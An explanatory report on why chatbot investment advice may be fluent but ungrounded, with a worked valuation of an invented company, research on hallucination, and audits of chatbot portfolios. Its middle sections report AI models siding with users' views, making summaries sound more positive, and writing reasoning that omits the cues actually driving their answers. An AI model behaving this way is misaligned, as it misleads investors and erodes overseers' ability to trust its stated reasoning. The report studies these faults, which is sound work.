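# Fluent but ungrounded: the risk of relying on language models for financial analysis

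## What investment analysis is, and what a language model produces when asked for it

Investment analysis means judging whether an asset, such as a share in a company, is worth its price. Banks, fund managers and research firms employ analysts to do this, and private investors have long read the analysts' reports or attempted a rougher version themselves. Many private investors now ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. These chatbots run on language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to continue text, and then train further to answer requests. When asked about a share, a chatbot usually produces a well-organised case for buying or selling it, in the vocabulary and tone of a professional.

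That tone is weak evidence that any analysis took place. Fluency, meaning how well-formed, coherent and assured a text reads, is separate from grounding, the tie between a statement and a source or calculation that supports it. A language model can produce fluent text with no valuation behind it, and the content may then follow press coverage, popular opinion or the user's own view. Comparing such text with a worked valuation is the easiest way to see what is missing.

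### One company at two growth rates

Fundamental analysis estimates what an asset is worth from the size of its expected cash flows and the uncertainty about receiving them (Damodaran, 2023, *Valuation*, lecture notes from New York University's business school).

Brindle is an invented company that makes kettles and toasters and has no debt. One share costs $40. Last year Brindle earned $2.50 per share, reinvested $1.00 of that in factories and new products, and had $1.50 left. The $1.50 is its free cash, the money it could pay out to shareholders after funding its growth. The share price divided by the earnings per share, here 40 / 2.50 = 16, is the price-to-earnings ratio, or P/E. Investors use it as a quick gauge of how expensive a share is, but it isn't enough on its own, because a P/E of 16 is cheap for a company that will grow fast and expensive for one that won't.

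To value the share, an analyst goes through the steps that Damodaran sets out: choose a discount rate, establish the current cash flow, then estimate how it will grow. The discount rate is the yearly return an investor demands for tying up money in something this risky. Suppose it is 9%. A dollar due in a year's time is then worth about 92 cents today. If free cash grows by 4% a year, next year's payment is $1.56, worth $1.43 today, and the payment after that is $1.62, worth $1.37 today. The amounts keep shrinking, so even an endless series of them adds up to a finite sum. When growth is constant the sum has a short formula, next year's cash divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate:

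1.50 × 1.04 / (0.09 − 0.04) = $31.20

At $40, the share is too expensive. Now let free cash grow by 6% instead:

1.50 × 1.06 / (0.09 − 0.06) = $53.00

At $40, the share is a bargain. Brindle's accounts and products are the same in both cases, but adding two percentage points to assumed future growth has raised the value by 70%. The break-even growth rate is just above 5%, so anyone who pays $40 and wants a 9% return is betting on at least that much growth, whether or not they have thought about it.

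An analyst of Brindle therefore has to defend a growth estimate, and can start from the 40% of earnings that the company reinvests. If each reinvested dollar earns 10 cents a year, earnings grow by 0.40 × 10% = 4%. If it earns 15 cents, they grow by 6%. The argument about the share is then about how much new factories and products will earn, which the analyst can estimate from the returns on earlier projects, rivals' prices and orders from large retailers. The estimate may still be wrong, but a reader can see where the analyst made the mistake.

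Real valuations are more elaborate. Analysts usually rebuild a company's financial statements, forecast them year by year for several years, and then apply a constant "terminal" growth rate, a method called discounted cash flow analysis. Competent people using this method reach different values. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared valuation workbooks that different professionals had built for the same companies. The median gap between two professionals' share values was 25%, and their terminal growth rates matched within the study's tolerance in only 27% of pairs. Some workbooks drew on different years' accounts, but even in pairs that used the same year's, the two share values were never within 10% of each other. An answer therefore does not have to hit one "right" price to count as analysis. Two good analysts might put Brindle at $36 and $45, but each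 should be able to name the growth rate behind the figure and give reasons for it.

### An answer that fits either case

The following chatbot answer about Brindle is also invented:

> Brindle looks like an attractive long-term investment. It has a strong, trusted brand, demand for its products is rising, and most analysts who cover the stock are bullish. Competition and higher material costs are risks to watch. At around $40, the shares offer a good balance of quality and growth potential.

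Every sentence in the answer could stand unchanged whether Brindle grows by 4% or 6%. Demand would rise and the brand could be trusted in either case, and the statement that most analysts are bullish describes only their opinions. Mentioning risks makes the answer seem balanced, but it doesn't quantify them, so they cannot affect the conclusion. The answer gives the share price but nothing to compare it with. Its conclusion may still turn out to be right. If Brindle grows by 6%, a reader who bought the shares will do well and will probably credit the chatbot.

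Researchers have recorded similar outputs. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a simulated case about a rally in semiconductor shares. The successful reasoning combined earnings calls, reports on industry capacity and geopolitical news. Leading language models, given the same material, focused on the biggest headline, contradicted themselves or produced a generic summary about strong demand.

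In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave models 36 short press-style statements about two unnamed companies and asked which share to buy. None of the statements contained a P/E ratio or a return on invested capital. Yet one type of explanation the researchers catalogued credits a company with "strong P/E ratios" and a good return on invested capital. This is a clear example of imitation, because the models used valuation terms when no valuation was possible. The catalogue draws on small open models, so it is poor evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

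### How a chatbot arrives at its answer

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes two main phases of training a language model. In the first, developers feed a neural network hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens (word-sized pieces of text) from books, websites and code, and the network learns to predict the next token. Whenever a prediction is off, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections. The resulting model can continue almost any text in a fitting style. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that can produce new Romantic poems after training on enough Romantic poetry. Similarly, a model that has learned the styles of brokers' reports and financial journalism can continue "Brindle is an attractive investment because" with the kind of phrase that usually follows, whether or not that phrase has any connection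 with Brindle's accounts.

The second phase trains this text-continuer to answer requests. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a separate "reward model" to predict which answer people prefer, and they then adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer variant skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers. Both methods rely on human preferences. A person comparing two answers about Brindle can tell in a minute which is clearer and more complete, but could need a day to find out whether 6% growth is defensible. Preference training therefore seems likely to reward the look of an analysis more dependably than its substance, at least on questions that raters have no time to check.

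Many recent models generate intermediate steps before the final answer, which lets them set out a calculation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits this technique with particular gains in mathematics and science. Many chatbots also have tools. With web search, the software fetches pages and places them in the text that the model continues. With a calculation tool, the model writes a short program, a computer runs it, and the result goes back into the text. *IPO Finance Agent* (2026), a test of analyst work on SpaceX's stock market listing, cites a finding that how well a system retrieves exact financial figures depends more on its access to tools than on the sophistication of the model. But search can help or hurt a valuation, because a search for Brindle would find its annual report and probably also a dozen articles recommending the stock.

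### Three failures

An answer can fall short of analysis because its figures are false, it makes no inference, or it repeats someone else's opinion.

False figures are the most familiar problem. If the chatbot gives Brindle's free cash as $2.10 instead of $1.50, the formula yields $43.68 even at 4% growth, and a share that was too expensive looks cheap. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) attributes such numbers to the way models work. A figure that looks right may have been predicted as a series of tokens rather than calculated, and models tend to fill gaps in the evidence with something plausible. That explanation fits a model working from memory better than one that uses a calculation tool, but a tool cannot correct a wrong input. In *DeepFinance*, Hahn, Shibata and colleagues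 (2026) gave 22 model configurations long private-equity and investment-banking assignments. In a lending task, the models correctly calculated how much debt a company could carry, but from the wrong earnings figure. A reader can often catch such errors by checking the company's accounts.

Missing inference is harder to spot, because every figure can be correct. "Brindle has no debt, a P/E of 16 and free cash of $1.50 a share, and is therefore undervalued" states three true facts but gives no reasoning that connects them to the conclusion. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) uses the term "narrative bias" for coherent causal explanations that the evidence does not justify. A model can also state a relevant fact and fail to work out what follows from it. In one of Hahn and colleagues' acquisition tasks, the buyer had the right to choose the closing date,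 and moving the date would have lowered the necessary offer by $1.25 million. Several attempts by frontier models identified that right, but none of them found the saving. The models were tested in November 2026, and the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6% of the graders' criteria across all the assignments.

Asking the chatbot to explain its answer only partly helps, because the explanation may not be faithful, meaning that the stated reason may not be what produced the answer. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* warns against treating a model's written reasoning as a direct record of how it reached a decision.

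An answer based on borrowed opinion uses true figures and real inference, but it starts from someone else's verdict. "The average analyst target is $50, which is 25% above the price, so the share is a buy" is correct arithmetic and a sensible argument. The valuation in it comes from the analysts. If they assumed growth near 6%, the answer also depends on that assumption, which the reader never sees. This is harmless if the answer makes clear that it relies on someone else's opinion. It is a problem when the answer reads as independent work, or when the opinion has no identifiable owner and is just the general tone of what people have written. In the latter case, the answer can be influenced by both sentiment (how favourably people speak of an asset, whatever its worth) and media attention (how much coverage a company gets, favourable or not).

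Toghrul Aghbabali, a doctoral student in finance, argues in CFA Institute's *Attention Bias in AI-Driven Investing* (2026) that the attention a company receives could by itself tilt a model's output, because large, heavily traded companies dominate the text that models learn from. If he is right, a model would write cautiously about a small industrial firm with improving margins and little coverage, but optimistically about a famous technology share even as its valuation became riskier. The mechanism is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece that reports no test of its own, so the idea remains a hypothesis.

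### Why a profit does not settle the matter

Whether a chatbot's picks made money is a weak test of its analysis, and explaining why requires a few terms. An index is a basket of shares chosen by a fixed method, such as the 500 large American companies of the S&P 500, and investors use its return to measure the market. Excess return is a portfolio's return minus that of a comparison index. If a chatbot's portfolio gains 12% in a year when the index gains 9%, its excess return is three percentage points.

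Those three points may have nothing to do with valuation. The portfolio may have held only a few shares and got lucky. Diversification, which means spreading money across many different assets so that no single one matters too much, reduces the role of luck. The chatbot may also have favoured shares that were already rising. Momentum means both a recent rise or fall in a price and the strategy of buying what has risen, which a simple spreadsheet can apply using prices alone. Abnormal return is the return that remains after allowing for a portfolio's known risks and styles. If a mechanical momentum portfolio of similar risk would have gained 11%, the chatbot's abnormal return is one percentage point.

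A language model's investment decisions can be profitable even when its reasoning is weak. In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, four of the five models beat the expert benchmark for profitability, but their reasoning scores varied widely, with notable weaknesses in tying arguments to actual events.

### When models do the real work

A language model can do more than imitate. Lu and colleagues gave 24 agents (language models that work through a task in steps, using tools) three years of a company's audited accounts and a programming tool, and asked for a complete valuation with linked financial statements, a discounted cash flow calculation, and a memo giving sources for the key assumptions. The agents had no internet access, and the researchers withheld brokers' forecasts, so the agents had no current opinion to copy. Many of them produced a usable workbook every time.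 The best, Claude Fable 5, passed 93% of the checks on construction and 78% of those on judgment, typically in about 20 minutes. It scored 53.4 out of 100 overall, above finance students, who averaged 43.2 on the same kind of task, but below junior analysts (66.0) and senior analysts (88.3).

All 24 agents did better at building the model than at choosing what to put in it. They defined free cash flow correctly in 98% of cases, but they separated the spending that keeps a business going from the spending that makes it grow in only 2%. For Brindle, an estimate of 4% or 6% would need that information. The discount rates were also suspiciously round, with 40% being multiples of half a percentage point, compared with 12% in the professionals' workbooks.

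Those results date from July 2026, and newer models score higher on at least some analyst work. On Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, a test of core financial-analyst tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 led in November 2026 with 69.47%. Claude Opus 4.8 led the frontier models on the previous version with 53.9%, although the two versions may not be strictly comparable.

A chatbot may therefore have valued Brindle properly or only written as if it had, and the finished prose can look the same either way. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, calls this problem a "fluency trap". To tell the two apart, someone has to check where the figures came from and what happens to the verdict when the facts change. If the return on Brindle's new factories drops from 15% to 10%, a real valuation has to fall from $53 to about $31, but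 an invented answer could stay the same.

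## Why a model can repeat popular opinion in the form of analysis

A chatbot's assessment of Brindle can draw on the text its model learned from, the pages its software has fetched, and what the user has said about the company. Popular opinion can enter through any of these, and the way developers train and score models can then make it sound like a finding. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation directly, while other parts are inferences from how training works.

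### Famous companies fill the text

Aghbabali's hypothesis about media attention depends on large companies dominating training text. The text about Apple is probably mostly news and opinion, with few worked valuations, while a small company like Brindle might appear in little besides its own annual reports. A model can therefore produce a familiar verdict on Apple far more easily than it can estimate the company's growth.

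Models tend to answer questions about well-known companies more accurately. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked models more than 197,000 questions about the yearly revenue of 17,621 companies listed in the United States. They counted an answer as correct if it came within 10% of the true figure. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high for a company ten times as large. Correct answers were also more common for companies whose shares were held by many users of the trading app Robinhood.

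A model may have more information about some companies without favouring them, and the evidence that it favours them is weaker. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) found a significant preference for larger companies in four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and attributes it to a "popularity effect" of richer training text. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) found that recommendations lean towards firms with high media exposure, which suggests the same cause. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because large companies differ from small ones in many ways besides coverage. *Your AI, Not Your View* also found that most of the models it tested preferred a contrarian argument (buy what has fallen) to a momentum argument, which simple crowd-following would not predict. A more direct test would be to train copies of one model on favourable and unfavourable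 text and compare their judgements.

Another approach is to hide the name. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, gave a model figures on valuation, growth, profitability and dividends for about 500 large American companies and asked for the 20 best value investments. The model ranked them once with ticker symbols (the short codes that identify shares) and once with anonymous codes. Over five repeats, only 12 to 14 of the 20 picks appeared on both lists. Some of that difference may be ordinary variation between runs, but names also affected the model's reasoning in the paper's main experiment, on targets for cancer drugs. When Claude could see that a gene was the famous KRAS, it ranked the gene first instead of fifth and cited its "proven therapeutic tractability", which was not in the data. Names mattered more when the data were ambiguous. The named and anonymous lists overlapped by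 90% for a cancer with a few clear drivers and by 75% for one with many weak candidates. If the same holds for shares, reputation will have most influence when the financial data don't clearly favour one company over another, which is usual in stock picking.

### What a search adds

A web search tends to return opinion as well as a company's accounts, because outsiders publish far more about most companies than the companies do. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) classified roughly 159,000 citations in answers on many subjects. News media, industry portals, and social media and independent creators supplied about 69% of them, while companies' own sites supplied 12.9%. A model may also treat the frequency of statements about a company as evidence of its quality, as some of the explanations catalogued by Mai and colleagues did.

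How much a system draws on forum opinion depends on the product. For *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 general queries to several systems. Social media and forums made up 0.1% of the citations from GPT-4o-mini with search, but 8.5% of those in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above its search results. The GPT figure may understate what ordinary users see, because the researchers queried the model through OpenAI's programming interface. In a study by Anthony Lee, reported by AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, the browser versions cited the forum site Reddit far more often, in 17% of ChatGPT's responses, 20% of Perplexity's and 44% of those from Google's AI Mode, though never in Claude's. For questions like "is X worth it?", which resemble "should I buy this share?", the rate for AI Mode was 71%. Lee's figures are reported second-hand, so the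 exact numbers deserve some caution.

There is little evidence specific to investment. Temso, a marketing company, lists Reddit among ChatGPT's leading sources on the subject in its *Investment Management AI Visibility Report (Q3 2026)*. The British consumer organisation Which? asked five free AI tools 15 personal finance questions in 2026, and several answers cited Reddit or YouTube. For the question about investing, Google's AI Overviews linked to a video on an enthusiast's channel that promoted shares.

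Readers can see a chatbot's citations, but usually not its training data. A few open models, such as AI2's OLMo, are released with theirs, but the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish their data. Outsiders cannot tell how much of it is forum posts, or how many of those posts discuss stocks. It is therefore a guess to say that a chatbot describes a stock favorably because its model was trained on Reddit.

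Search can change the tone of an answer as well as its content. In Huang and colleagues' test, tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's text without search and 1.5% with it. Words expressing certainty also fell, from 1.0% to 0.7%, although the paper describes confident language as preserved. Tentative words fell by a somewhat larger proportion, but the change in tone was milder than the paper's summary suggests.

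Search may also make answers more alike. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had four OpenAI models build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients. With search, the portfolios became more diversified, but the three GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios. Ross and Lo suggest that search anchored the models to a common set of current products.

### Ratings that favour assurance and agreement

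Suppose a user writes, "I think Brindle is a bargain. Do you agree?" One possible answer is a confident case for 6% growth. Another is that the price already reflects expected growth of about 5%, and the accounts don't show whether Brindle can beat that. The second is better analysis, but the first may well get the higher rating.

Two tendencies among the people who rate model responses make a model likely to repeat popular opinion in the form of analysis. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review, reports that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference from them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that raters also prefer responses that agree with them. Training on such ratings can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user.

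*The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026) found that information about the user affected a score that was supposed to depend only on a company's filing. After the researchers tried to remove this effect, what remained on DeepSeek-V3.1 was roughly two to four times as large for small companies as for large ones. A model's analysis of Brindle can therefore still reflect opinion despite the company's thin coverage, because the user's own view can take the place of published ones.

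A model can also add enthusiasm when it summarises its sources. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* cites a finding that summaries tend to make neutral or negative text sound more positive. A chatbot that summarises a dull annual report might therefore make it sound like good news even if no outside commentator had praised the company.

### Why guessing pays

An analysis needs figures, and a model that lacks one can leave it out or invent it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, explains why models often invent them.

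Their argument starts from the first phase of training. Some facts follow a pattern that a model can learn, such as spelling. Others are arbitrary, such as a person's birthday or what Brindle spent on factories in 2019, and a model that has not met them cannot work them out. Kalai and colleagues show that any text generator can double as a judge of truth: take the probability it gives to a statement, and call the statement valid if that probability is above a threshold. Where no judge could separate true statements from false ones, the generator must therefore produce false ones. In symbols,

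error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the judge is wrong on an equal mix of true and false statements. The fraction, valid answers divided by wrong ones, is usually tiny. For example, a question about a birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match its training text, and ordinary first-phase training keeps it small.

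For arbitrary facts, the error rate should therefore be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, because if many facts appear only once, many more never appear. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Newspapers report Apple's revenue often, but Brindle's factory spending might appear in only one filing.

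The second phase could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and setting the penalty for errors to match. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%.

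In Shah and colleagues' revenue questions, a tenfold increase in company size raised GPT-4o's odds of giving a wrong figure by about 10%, alongside the much larger rise in correct ones. The theory might instead lead one to expect the most invented figures for obscure companies. But the models could also give no figure, and they did so more often for small companies. They had apparently learned not to answer when a name was unfamiliar, and a famous name made them more likely to answer, rightly or wrongly.

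Whether language models must sometimes invent facts depends partly on definitions. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues dispute claims that invention is inevitable, arguing that a system with a database, a calculator and the option of saying "I don't know" need never state a falsehood. The two results may be compatible, since "I don't know" doesn't match the true answer but isn't a false one either. For an investor, a chatbot that says it can't find Brindle's free cash is much safer than one that makes up a number.

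### Reasons that did not produce the answer

A chatbot's explanation will reveal borrowed opinion only if the explanation is faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out three requirements for faithfulness. The step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers, called its chain of thought, must affect the answer; the answer must depend on that reasoning; and the reasoning must leave out no important cause of the answer.

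In one of their examples, a trigonometry problem came with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that passed through 0.8 and arrived at 4. Researchers who examined the network's internal activity found that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that would lead to 4. A model could value Brindle the same way, starting from "bargain" and picking the 6% growth rate that justifies it. Human analysts can do this too. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly switched.

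Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a cue. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, for example, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a line saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. They kept the cases in which the answer changed to that option, presumably because of the cue, and checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the cue.

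Models often do not mention the cues that influenced their answers. In Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues it had used in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Rates were lower on harder questions. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. When the cue was somebody's opinion, the average was 53.9%. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the preliminary reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who reads only the answer would miss most of them. These percentages are approximate, because different ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

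Some researchers think such tests exaggerate the problem. Zaman (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reports that models given more room to write mentioned the cue up to 90% of the time in some settings, so some omissions may be due to short answers. A more important objection is that a model can follow "a professor says B" without any reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the independent evaluator METR replaced simple cues with puzzles that the models could not solve without writing out steps. In 21,272 runs, it found only three in which a model plausibly hid both its reasoning and its use of the clue. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why: a model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next token, so a longer calculation has to use the written text as working memory. The paper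 adds that other relevant reasoning may still go unwritten.

A single share valuation can contain both kinds of reasoning. Ten years of discounted cash flows are hard to calculate without writing out the steps, so the written arithmetic probably did produce the $53. But a model can choose 6% growth over 4%, or call the company "attractive", without writing out any steps. The arithmetic may therefore show how the model calculated the value, while the reason it gives for the growth rate may not be why it chose that rate. Brindle's value depends mostly on the growth rate.

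Experiments on other subjects fit this division. Wan, Jia and Li (2025) found in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the more strongly a small model favoured an answer beforehand, the more its written reasoning tended to support that answer. They argue that this helps explain why writing out steps improves answers to mathematics questions more than answers to common-sense questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues, using mostly non-mathematical questions, found that reasoning changed the initial answer in about a quarter of cases for ordinary and reasoning-trained models, and in 65% of cases for models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. An unchanged answer does not prove that the reasoning had no effect, since a model may consider alternatives and return to its first choice.

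Asking a model for reasons can also change its answer. In a housing experiment in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), asking for a rationale before the answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of the models' main choices. A user who asks a chatbot for reasons before its view of Brindle may therefore get reasons for a different view from the one it would otherwise have given.

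### When the consensus is good advice

Popular opinion is sometimes what a user needs. "Diversify and keep fees low" is widespread advice, and it works however many people follow it. The benefit of low fees, for example, is arithmetic. If $10,000 grows at 6% a year for 30 years, it becomes about $57,400. An extra fee of one percentage point reduces the growth to 5% and the final amount to about $43,200.

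In the Which? test, chatbots did best on questions whose accurate answers were easy to find online, such as how to pay off debt. But no tool scored above 67% for accuracy, and several answers on investing left out basic advice, such as holding shares for at least five years.

Picking a share is different because even a correct forecast of fast growth is no reason to buy if the price already reflects it. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk note that asset prices respond rapidly to news and shifts in sentiment. If everyone comes to believe that Brindle will grow by 6% a year, buyers will bid the share up to about $53, and the opinion is then "priced in". If they are right, someone who buys at $53 earns only the ordinary 9% return that Brindle's risk calls for. If growth turns out to be 4%, the share is worth $31.20, and the buyer has overpaid by $21.80.

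Prices don't absorb every opinion perfectly, and a little-followed company may stay mispriced for some time. But a chatbot is least likely to find a helpful consensus about such a company, because few people have written about it. To profit, an investor generally needs to know something that the price does not reflect, and a summary of what most people think is unlikely to contain it.

### Four tests

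Four tests follow from the ways an answer can go wrong:

1. The figures trace to a source. Brindle's free cash of $1.50 a share should agree with its accounts, which guards against invented numbers.
2. The sums are right. With 4% growth and a 9% discount rate, the formula has to give $31.20.
3. The answer moves when the fundamentals change. Suppose Brindle's cash becomes riskier and the discount rate rises to 10%. Even with 6% growth, the value drops from $53 to $39.75, and at a price of $40 the case for buying disappears.
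4. The answer stays put when irrelevant things change. The value should be the same whether the user loves or hates the kettles, and whichever paragraph of the annual report comes first.

The last two tests do not require a known correct answer. Ross and Lo point out that reasonable advisers disagree about the best portfolio, but a researcher can still measure which facts about the client affect the recommendation. Both tests are needed, because a chatbot that always recommends Brindle passes the fourth but fails the third, while one that reacts to every change of wording may pass the third but fail the fourth.

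A company's name should not outweigh its accounts, but it can lead the model to recall relevant information that the supplied figures don't show, such as a lawsuit. Cuccarese therefore treats a change in the ranking after the names are hidden as a measure of outside influence, without assuming that the anonymous ranking is better. An investor who follows an answer that passes all four tests can still lose money, because Brindle may grow more slowly than anyone could have expected from its accounts.

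## What chatbots recommend: audits of their portfolios and advice

Researchers audit a chatbot's financial advice by sending it questions a household might ask and comparing the answers with a benchmark, such as a stock index or an economic model of saving. The results depend heavily on the question. When researchers asked for shares that would beat the market, chatbots recommended a short list of large, famous technology companies. A more recent model gave mostly sound, conventional advice when ordinary people asked in their own words how to save and invest.

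An audit records what a chatbot recommends but not why, and most of the audits can't fully separate the influence of press coverage from that of company size.

### Portfolios meant to beat the market

For *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, a preliminary working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected stock recommendations every day from ChatGPT 5.0 and 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. From 22 August 2025, they asked for a portfolio of stocks that would beat a market index over one year. A month later, they also began asking ChatGPT 5.0 to manage an existing portfolio actively. In pre-tests, the wording and tone of the request made no difference. The most detailed figures come from Altiorem's summary of the paper, published in an online library of finance research.

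The researchers recorded each recommendation before anyone knew how the shares would do. This prevented a model from picking winners it had already read about, a serious problem in tests on past data.

ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about 20 stocks and put 18–20% of the money into the chip designer Nvidia. Gemini's portfolios held a median of 4.5 stocks. On average, semiconductor companies made up 40.9% of the chatbots' portfolios. ThinkAdvisor, a trade publication for financial advisers, quotes the paper as finding that ChatGPT's portfolio became more concentrated as the chatbot managed it, and that the Claude, Grok and Gemini models seemed to do the same.

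The recommended shares were mostly in large companies whose prices had already been rising, so the portfolios tilted towards momentum. The shares were also expensive relative to the companies' net assets. Their average book-to-market ratio (net assets divided by market value) was 0.24, compared with 0.71 for companies in general. They were risky too, with an average beta of 1.6. Beta measures how strongly a share tends to move with the market, so a 10% fall in the market would typically mean a fall of about 16% in the portfolio. In January 2026 the researchers added a prompt in which they asked for a beta between 0.9 and 1.1, and the models repeatedly produced portfolios near the top of that range.

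Some of this follows from the request, since someone who asks for stocks to beat an index has ruled out buying the index and has to accept some concentration. But the request did not require putting a fifth of the money in one company or limiting the portfolio to four or five stocks.

### What one bad share would cost

Suppose a household puts $10,000 into ChatGPT's portfolio, including $1,800 to $2,000 in Nvidia. If Nvidia's share price then falls by 40% and no other share moves, the household loses $720 to $800, or 7% to 8% of its investment. If it had split the money equally among 20 shares, including Nvidia, it would have lost $200. In an S&P 500 fund it would have lost about $320, because Nvidia made up roughly 8% of that index in late 2025.

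The other shares probably would move, because whatever hurt Nvidia that badly, such as a slump in data-centre spending, would be likely to hurt other chip companies too. A list of 20 companies can look diversified even when many of them depend on the same customers. With 40.9% of the money in semiconductors, a 40% fall across the industry would cost the household $1,636.

### Were the picks any good?

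Over six months, the chatbots' portfolios beat the S&P 500 by 1.748 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. But a portfolio with a beta of 1.6 should beat a rising market even if its holdings were chosen without skill. If the index gains 5%, the portfolio should gain roughly 8%.

Carlin and colleagues therefore compared each share with a group of companies of similar size, book-to-market ratio and recent price rise. The advantage shrank to 0.644 points, which was too small to distinguish from luck. An investor who bought large, expensive, recently rising shares by a mechanical rule would have done about as well. The result gives no evidence of stock-picking skill, though a small real advantage could easily go undetected in a six-month trial.

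Trading costs would make the active portfolios look worse. ChatGPT 5.0 replaced 3.13% of its portfolio on an average day, and Claude replaced 9.05%. At that rate, Claude would trade more than 22 times the portfolio's value over a year of about 250 trading days. If each trade cost 0.1% of the amount traded, the household would pay over 2% of its savings a year.

### A plainer question to older models

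Chatbots also recommended concentrated portfolios when nobody asked them to beat the market. For *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) wrote prompts from an investor with $10,000 asking which products to buy and how much to put in each. The investor was 15, 30 or 50 years old and willing to take few, some or a lot of risks. The researchers sent each of the nine resulting prompts ten times to each of the 2023 versions of ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, 270 prompts in total.

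They compared the answers with a Vanguard fund that holds shares from around the world in proportion to company size. The chatbots' portfolios were riskier on all five of their measures:

| Risk | Chatbots' portfolios | World fund |
|---|---|---|
| Geography: share of equities in US companies | over 93% | 59% |
| Sectors: weight in technology and in consumer cyclicals (such as carmakers) | over 5 and 8 points above the fund | – |
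| Trend chasing: money in the three most heavily traded shares of the past three months | up to 27.9% | 9% |
| Active investing: money in single shares or actively managed funds | over 51% | none |
| Cost: yearly fund fees | significantly higher | 0.07% |

Not all of these differences are mistakes. The prompts were in English and gave the budget in dollars, which was some reason to assume an American user, and many American investors prefer American shares. The prompt also asked for names and ticker symbols, which may have led the models to list individual companies. The averages also obscure large differences between users. Trend chasing was as low as 0.67% for cautious investors, but reached 38.18% for those who said they would take a lot of risk.

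About 95% of the answers included a disclaimer, usually advice to do one's own research or consult a professional. The recommendations were moderately to highly assertive, and all came with a plausible explanation. Such a disclaimer may protect the company that runs the chatbot, but the user won't learn from it that the portfolio is concentrated in one country or a few industries.

Newer models still had the problem in late 2024. Winder and colleagues sent almost the same prompt to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and collected 90 answers. The portfolios were again riskier than the world fund, and they had higher fees and were more concentrated by sector than the 2023 models' portfolios.

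### Which warnings helped

The researchers then tested whether a user could get a better portfolio from ChatGPT by adding a sentence to the prompt. When they added "I don't want to pay any management fees", fees fell only slightly, over 48% of the money still went into individual shares or active funds, and trend chasing didn't decrease.

A broader warning worked better: "Avoid common investment mistakes such as lack of diversification, cluster risks, and active management." It cut the actively invested share by over 32% and reduced trend chasing to about the level of the world fund. The portfolios also held less in technology and consumer cyclicals, but American companies still made up about 80% of the shares, and fees stayed above the benchmark.

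The difference between the results of the two prompts suggests that ChatGPT could produce a more diversified portfolio but didn't do so by default. This is only partly reassuring, because a user who knows to warn against cluster risk already understands the portfolio's main flaw, while a beginner is unlikely to think of giving that warning.

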